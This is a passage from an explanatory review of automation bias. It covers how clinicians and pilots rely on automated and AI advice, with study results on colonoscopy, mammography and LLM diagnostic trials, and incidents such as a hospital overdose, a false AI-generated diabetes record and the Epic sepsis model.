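| After its introduction, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex, and symptoms such as bleeding. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the decline may have involved mostly less dangerous growths.

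The last row shows that even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it. That difference could be chance. The doctors could also have become less attentive in all procedures, with or without AI, and the AI made up for only part of this. Or something unrelated to AI, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection throughout.

The mix of patients probably did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that a heavier workload might explain the result. But any increase in workload was smaller than this rise, because the study counted diagnostic examinations, which partly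 replaced the suspended screening. A different mix of patients seems at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped show whether they had become less careful.

If doctors do look less carefully on days without AI, some trials may have exaggerated its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues point out that these trials compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it. If the second group does worse than it did before the trial, the AI will appear to help more than it does.

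### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

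| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but neither group's detection changed significantly from the first period to the last. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last period, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A large lasting loss is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a moderate one.

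This study did not directly replicate the Polish one, because the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors no longer have AI. If so, both results could be right, and "deskilling" would be a misleading word for the Polish one. In three months, doctors with decades of experience are more likely to get used to having help than to forget what an adenoma looks like. To test this properly, a trial would have to measure detection both while doctors alternate and after they stop using AI.

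Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. That study lasted three years, so the doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

### The recoveries that nobody counts

Accidents are a poor guide to how often people can take over, because investigators look hardest at the cases where people failed to. Several of the crews described earlier switched off faulty automation and landed safely, including the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before its crash. The crews who lost their airspeed readings in incidents before the Air France 447 crash also kept control, even without following the procedure.

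The rate of such recoveries is hard to estimate. The BEA found that crews often reported incidents too vaguely for investigators to learn much from them, and that voice recordings were frequently missing. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot, corrects the flight path and carries on may not think there is anything to report. Successful recoveries then go unrecorded, along with faults that a later crew may be unable to handle.

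Automation can make flying safer even if it makes people worse at taking over. Suppose manual flying led to 100 dangerous situations per million flights and crews recovered from 99% of them, leaving one accident per million flights. If automation reduced the dangerous situations to ten but crews recovered from only 95%, there would be one accident per two million flights. With these invented numbers, automation would be safer as long as crews recovered from more than 90% of the dangerous situations. After the Asiana investigation, Hart said that automation had made aviation safer even though this crew had relied on it too much.

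People's contribution to safety is harder to see in statistics, which mostly count what goes wrong. The National Academies published a report on that contribution in 2026, the third in its *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* series, which the US Congress requested. The report credits the industry's safety record to technology, operating practices and regulation as well as to the professionalism of pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. It recommends better workforce data and more analysis of successful performance, so that airlines and regulators can act before problems appear in the usual safety figures. To measure how well pilots take over from automation, airlines and regulators would need to record the disconnections that crews handled without trouble as well as those that ended badly.

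## How far does wrong AI advice change clinicians' decisions?

Wrong AI advice leads clinicians to give up some correct decisions, but estimates of how many vary widely because researchers test different tasks and count differently. According to an older pooled estimate, wrong decision support makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) attributes this figure to *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017).

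The 26% is a relative increase, so if doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice on every case would raise that to about 25. The estimate comes from a small body of research on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and prescribing drugs. Only six of the 40 studies in Lyell and Coiera's review were in health care, and few of the 40 reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control group. The review's search ended in 2015, so the review covers no LLMs.

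### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested category for each, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

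| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Right advice probably raised the radiologists' scores, so wrong advice may account for only part of the gap.

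The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it is a poor guide to how often they would be misled at work or to the total harm. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but 78.5% if only 2% were. Rarer errors might also be harder to catch, for the reasons given earlier. However, nothing was at stake in the experiment, and invented errors may not resemble those of a real system.

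When an AI misses something, clinicians can miss it too, which is called an omission error. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A lack of help from the AI can't explain the drop, because the same readers did better with no AI at all. However, the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

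Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a real AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 hospital X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants, who were radiographers and radiography students, each assessed three examinations. The AI's feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when it was wrong. It also did not help students with examinations that showed an abnormality. Participants said they trusted the AI less by the end, so people may adjust at least their stated trust after using a poor system.

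### Training and explanations

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

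Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the gap in the cases that contained them was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect these doctors. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so, as in the mammogram experiment, some of the gap may exist because one group did not receive good advice.

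Doctors can also make worse decisions by ignoring good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with conventional resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither explanation. If doctors did dismiss good suggestions, a general warning to distrust AI could lead them to dismiss more.

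Another approach is to show doctors the reasons for the advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested image-based explanations in a randomised experiment with written cases. According to the summary in *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the harm.

This is less surprising given that such explanations typically highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. The highlights can reveal that the AI relied on something irrelevant, but a highlight over the right part of a lung does not show that the diagnosis is correct. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

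### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations seem like a better safeguard, because a doctor can read the source and judge whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They used CORA, a system that searches medical texts for relevant passages, passes them to an LLM, and displays the LLM's answer with the passages it cites.

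Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

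| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 kept, 6 spoiled |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 kept, 17 spoiled |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 corrected, 61 still wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | None corrected |

Chanda and colleagues use two rates to describe how the doctors relied on CORA:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right one ÷ all cases where the doctor was wrong and CORA right = 110/171 = 64.3%

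relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the doctor was right and CORA wrong = 31/48 = 64.6%

A doctor who accepted all the good advice and rejected all the bad would score 100% on both measures, while one who accepted everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. These doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected good advice and accepted bad advice about a third of the time each. Wrong advice can't account for all 23 answers that changed from right to wrong, because in six of those cases CORA had agreed with the doctor's right answer.

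The results changed sharply with whether the doctor thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Doctors had some reason to give weight to apparent support, since CORA was right in 84% of the cases in this table with apparent support and 67% of those without it. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, a doctor who could get nothing more from the passages would be right to follow CORA more readily when the passages seemed to support it.

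But a closer reading of the sources might have exposed some of the errors. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, and that doctors did not reliably distinguish a passage about the right disease or drug from one that answered the question. The session was meant to last 20 to 30 minutes, which left less than two minutes per question to give two answers and judge every passage.

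The study does not show that the citations caused doctors to switch. The researchers recorded how convincing each doctor found the passages but did not randomly assign doctors to more or less convincing ones. Doctors who were unsure of their first answer might have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change their answer. The most striking figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 83%.

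Every answer in the study included citations, so the study also doesn't show that doctors would do better without them. In an experiment mentioned earlier, people relied less on an LLM's wrong answers when it cited sources. Both findings could be true if citations help readers reject some errors but make others more convincing.

The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look might explain some of the improvement, though probably not much. In the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA were both wrong, no doctor then found the right answer, although CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged them from looking further.

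In this experiment, CORA used the LLM Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The researchers chose an open-weight model so that a clinic could run it on its own computers and keep patients' data there. By the counts above, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. In a separate benchmark, it scored 93% with GPT-5. A better model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to follow, but the study can't show whether the remaining ones would be easier or harder to reject.

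The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. In a clinic where doctors see the AI's answer first, they might therefore abandon more correct answers than they did here.

### Would they have made the mistake anyway?

A doctor whose diagnosis matches a wrong AI suggestion has not necessarily followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Madrid and simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced suggestions in the background without showing them to the doctor, which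 let the study account for matches that would have happened anyway.

Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the display and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. They could not look anything up in either condition, so the benefit might be smaller in ordinary practice. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, as an author affiliation.

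When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the display (57%). It also matched in 19 of 47 consultations without the display (40%), where the doctor could not have been following the AI. Difficult cases evidently led doctors and the AI to the same mistakes. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which is compatible with no effect or a large one. It also suggests that counting every match as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem.

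The AI raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of the cases and lowered it by nearly 8 in the easiest quarter. This is plausible, since doctors have little to gain from help with a case they would get right anyway. But the researchers graded difficulty by how often the unaided doctors in the same study failed. If those doctors happened to do well on a case, it would be graded as easy and the AI would look harmful, while a case on which they were unlucky would be graded as hard and the AI would look helpful. The pattern needs testing on cases graded in advance.

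The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows that how far wrong advice changes decisions also depends on what counts as an error. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One form of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

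By that standard, the AI did more harm than good. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's side of the cutoff and was wrong, and in 29 cases an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the AI's side and was right. Yet on average, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages with the AI than without it. They were off by 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 without it when they had no time limit, and by 12.2 and 15.3 points when they had a ten-second countdown.

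Both results can be true. Suppose the true figure is 28%. An expert who changes an estimate from 40% to 24% is now four points off instead of 12, but has crossed to the wrong side of the threshold. If the true figure is 50%, changing an estimate from 80% to 60% cuts the error from 30 points to 10 but doesn't change the count. The count matters more when the estimate determines whether a laboratory can run the test.

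Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, as 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance. The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because the experiment had no second round without it, and experts who judge the same image weeks apart will sometimes give estimates on different sides of the 25% line even without AI advice.

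Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 estimates made with the AI. The same calculation for CORA gives 17 of 736, or about 2%, which indicates how much harm wrong advice did across all decisions. Among only the cases in which the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the rate is 17 of 48, or 35%, which indicates how well doctors resisted wrong advice.

### AI in real breast screening

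The best evidence from practice is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each examination. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Sánchez brings those results together with the trial's earlier analyses, which cover nearly 106,000 women.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
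|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The small drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

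The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise when radiologists used AI. It should have risen if AI errors had often caused them to miss cancers that standard reading would have found. For a hospital deciding whether to use AI in this way, this is much better evidence than an experiment with invented suggestions. But the AI may still have misled radiologists, because a cancer it helped to find can offset one it caused a radiologist to overlook.

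The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer found between screenings. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would otherwise have been found later or never caused trouble. Earlier detection may save lives, but finding harmless cancers exposes women to treatment they do not need. None of the three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. The trial also tested one AI system in one national programme, and it did not examine whether radiologists lose skill, as some researchers suspect happens in colonoscopy.

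There is less evidence of this kind for LLMs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of general patterns could easily miss a doctor who occasionally adopts a wrong diagnosis.

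### How the average can improve while some patients lose

Advice changes accuracy in two opposite ways, and the average shows only the difference between them:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the AI is right × how often doctors switch) − (share where only the doctor is right × how often doctors give in)

For CORA, this gives

(171/736 × 0.643) − (48/736 × 0.354) = 0.149 − 0.023 = 0.126

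or a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The six answers that doctors spoiled although CORA had agreed with them reduce it to the observed 11.8.

Doctors gave up about a third of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, but there were more than three times as many cases in which CORA could help. They would have scored even higher by accepting every answer from CORA, which was 87.5% accurate, but they would then have given up all 48 right answers. As long as an AI is more accurate than its users, they will score higher on average accuracy by always accepting its answers.

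As with the automated aid in Skitka's experiment, the balance also depends on how serious the errors are. The doctors corrected 4.8 answers for each one they changed from right to wrong, so CORA would do harm overall if the average new error did more than 4.8 times as much harm as the average correction did good. This might happen if doctors tended to correct minor errors and abandon correct urgent diagnoses. The study can't show whether this happens, because it scored answers to test questions and followed no patients. Even when the total benefit is clear, it usually goes to different patients from those whose doctors abandon a correct diagnosis.

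Sánchez points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, while the evidence of harm comes mostly from small or weaker studies. The lack of strong evidence of harm is therefore not good evidence of safety. Chanda and colleagues want evaluations to report separately on cases where doctor and AI disagree, especially those where the AI is wrong. They cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

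## How have automated errors reached patients?

Automated errors have reached patients mainly through orders and records that later staff and software treated as already checked. In the experiments above, a wrong answer usually reached only the doctor who accepted it, but in a hospital or clinic other people then act on it.

### An overdose of 38½ tablets

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

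Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and wrote a book prompted by the case. He retells it in a podcast interview, Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). The error arose while a doctor was correcting an order. As Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains, a pharmacist had asked the doctor to change her original entry so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, or one tablet. She typed 160. But the software kept the unit from her first entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied her figure by the boy's weight. The number of tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms:

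160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets

The software alerted the doctor and then the pharmacist, and each dismissed the warning. A $7 million robot packed the tablets. Wachter thinks a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on.

The nurse, working on an unfamiliar ward, found the dose odd. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She then scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system showed that 38 more were due.

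| Safeguard | What it compared | Could it reveal the overdose? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's alert | The dose with safe limits | Yes | The doctor dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's alert | The dose with safe limits | Yes | The pharmacist dismissed it |
| Packing robot | Nothing beyond the order | No | It packed the full amount |
| Nurse's judgement | The dose with her experience | Yes | She had doubts but went ahead |
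| Barcode scan | The tablets with the order | No | It confirmed the order |

The nurse expected the scan to settle her doubts, but it could only check whether she was giving what the doctor had ordered. Wachter had not realised this either until he analysed the case.

Checking a dose against the order is still useful when the order is right. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 milligrams of an anti-seizure drug as 8,000. The patient died minutes after the infusion. The overdose would have taken 32 vials instead of four, and a machine that limited withdrawals to the ordered amount could have stopped it. *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates* reports that a robot that packed single doses for a geriatric ward more than halved the mismatches between what doctors ordered and what patients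 received. By that measure, however, the UCSF nurse made no error, because she gave exactly what was ordered.

The alerts could have stopped the overdose, but the staff had seen so many that they had learned to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the system raised many alerts for trivial reasons and did not distinguish a dangerous dose from a slight inaccuracy. The pharmacist was also sharing a small room with three colleagues while alerts appeared on nearly every order.

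Some designers had already tried to make serious warnings harder to dismiss. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a pediatric system that made doctors type an extreme dose a second time instead of clicking "OK". At UCSF, this would have helped only if the doctor had to retype the total of 6,160 milligrams. If she had to retype her original figure, she could have entered 160 again without noticing that the unit was wrong.

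The nurse meets the test for over-trust used earlier, because she had contrary evidence in her hand and time to ask about it. Most nurses would probably have wanted to ask, but she was new to the ward and feared looking foolish. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order. The case against the hospital is stronger, because it relied on alerts that its staff routinely dismissed. UCSF fired nobody, and Seegert reports that the hospital later changed its software and procedures.

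### The false diabetes record

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-20s said he had been invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025) reviewed his records and reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the diabetes diagnosis came from a summary marked as the work of "Annie AI".

Annie, a tool made by Anima Health for general practices, reads incoming letters and suggests a summary, tasks and clinical codes, the standard labels that record a patient's diagnoses and treatment. The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary did not mention this. It described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed doses of drugs he was not taking. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City". The address looks like placeholder text, but Anima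 did not answer Nolan's questions, so it is unclear how it got there.

A staff member was supposed to review the summary before it entered the record. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, told Nolan that the reviewer had spotted the mistake and started correcting it. The reviewer was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error".

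If Noble is right, the reviewer caught the error and so did not trust the AI too much, but the software still allowed someone to save the uncorrected draft. Replacing the draft as soon as the reviewer began editing it would have prevented this. Noble also said that a person must review every document before the practice files it. That requirement got the summary reviewed but did not ensure that the correction reached the record.

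The screening invitation presumably followed from the false diagnosis. The man discovered the source the next day, when a nurse taking a routine blood sample asked about his diabetes and they looked through his notes together. He was only briefly worried, but the same record could have misled a doctor treating him in an emergency.

Another health service employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. This explanation seems fairer than blaming the reviewer alone. People get distracted in any office, but before AI summaries, a distracted clerk was unlikely to add two serious diseases and a list of drugs to the medical record of a man with tonsillitis.

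Anima has given users conflicting messages about how far to trust Annie. In its *Release Notes* (2023) for an early version for patient requests, the company told clinicians to treat the output only as "food for thought". A year later, when it launched the document tool, Anima (2024) told practices that Annie "can't miss anything". In its *Trust Centre*, Anima holds users solely responsible for clinical decisions.

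The tool can save a lot of work. Anima's *A 900 Document Backlog to Same-Day Processing* (2025) describes two practices that receive 150 to 200 documents a day and at times had nearly 1,000 waiting. After a three-month trial, average handling time fell from 4 minutes 24 seconds to 2 minutes 3 seconds per document, and in the best month it was under a minute. The drop in the average would save the practices about six to eight hours of staff time a day. A shorter backlog is also safer, because an unread letter may contain an urgent result. Anima published no error rates with these figures, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from less careful reading. Nolan does not name the practice that filed the false record, and its reviewers may have worked quite differently from the staff at these two.

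Britain's medicines regulator had registered Annie as a Class I medical device, the category for low-risk products. Nolan reports that software may belong in a stricter class if people rely on its output for decisions about care. Anima was seeking the stricter classification. The London case suggests that even a summary that seems low-risk because it only saves typing can start to affect care as soon as someone files it.

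### Errors in AI-written notes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, can introduce errors into the record earlier. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. In another case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to give the patient a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. The health service in England uses 27 different scribes.

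A missing instruction may be harder to catch than a wrong drug name, because a doctor can recognise the wrong name on the page but has to remember giving the instruction to notice that it is missing. The watchdog says patients often find the errors, which suggests that the doctor's review misses some of them. British guidance on these tools, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, nevertheless describes clinicians reviewing the drafts and suggested codes.

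These errors actually occurred, although the watchdog's examples do not show that they injured anyone. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, also examined the danger of false text in medical records, but it did so in a simulation workshop with clinicians and AI experts. Its report helps identify what could go wrong but provides no evidence of how often it does.

### The Epic sepsis model

The risk of omission errors is clearest with software that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which also supplied UCSF's record system, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. It scores patients' risk every 15 minutes, and hospitals can alert staff when a score passes a chosen threshold.

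In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published an independent test of how well Epic's sepsis prediction model ranked patients, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays. A score of 1 means that patients with sepsis always rank above patients without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

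Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which they considered too imprecise. The timing of the scores also mattered. The first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a prediction may look accurate without telling the doctor anything new, so the Michigan researchers left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

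Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first model, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients. A hospital therefore could not assume that a good result elsewhere applied to its own patients.

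Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each site so the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

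| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Of the 1,345 patients in the Michigan analysis who developed sepsis, the model would have caught about 807 and missed 538. It would also have flagged more than 5,000 patients who did not have sepsis. Patients it did not flag had about a 2% chance of developing sepsis, compared with 4% for all patients, so a doctor could take the absence of an alert as mild reassurance but would sometimes be wrong to treat it as an all-clear.

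The last row of the table makes the omissions more serious. The new model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before a count was available. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.699 × 0.6). Some may have been so obviously ill that staff didn't need a prediction. But staff who don't know about this gap could mistake a missing score for a low one.

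So many false alerts can cause alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. A hospital could also reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more cases.

The study measured the model's accuracy and did not record whether staff ignored alerts, overlooked sepsis because no alert came, or saved more patients. It does suggest that the new model can help, because its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the site.

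An Epic spokesperson replied to a critical 2026 review of the company's prediction tools that the review mostly covered first-generation models, according to a statement reported by Vaidya. That is a fair defence of the new sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one in August 2025, when 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### How errors return to the data

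An error in a patient's record can become evidence for later decisions. This happened before AI, and software made it easier. Salber notes that doctors can copy a note repeatedly, along with any mistakes in it. She describes a friend who countersigned a junior doctor's note using a template that said he had examined the patient. He had not, but anyone reading the record would have seen two doctors agreeing.

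PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical* describes a doctor who ordered 100 milligrams of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug with a usual maximum of 10 milligrams a day. Another doctor had already entered the wrong dose in the patient's file, and the pharmacist also missed the error despite an alert.

An error can also pass through a step that is carried out correctly. *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a woman who arrived at a rehabilitation centre with a dose of the heart drug digoxin already ten times too high. The centre's software did not accept milligrams, so a doctor correctly converted the figure to micrograms, producing a properly written order for 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist overrode an alert that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, and a nurse copied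 the order into the list of drugs to give. The woman died. The account comes from a lawsuit that ended in a settlement, so its claims about who was at fault remain allegations.

People made the first mistake in both cases, but AI tools could pass on errors in the same way. In April 2026, two London hospital trusts were using a tool that drafts discharge letters from patients' records, according to EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool*. If a practice used another AI tool to summarise such a letter, a false diagnosis might pass from the hospital's record to the letter and then to the practice's record. A later reader would find the diagnosis in three places and might take them for independent sources. This chain is hypothetical, and the London diabetes case shows only its last part.

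Prediction models can change the data that hospitals later use to judge or retrain them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the record showed failing organs and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if the record showed a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the record will then meet the definition of sepsis and the alert will look correct.

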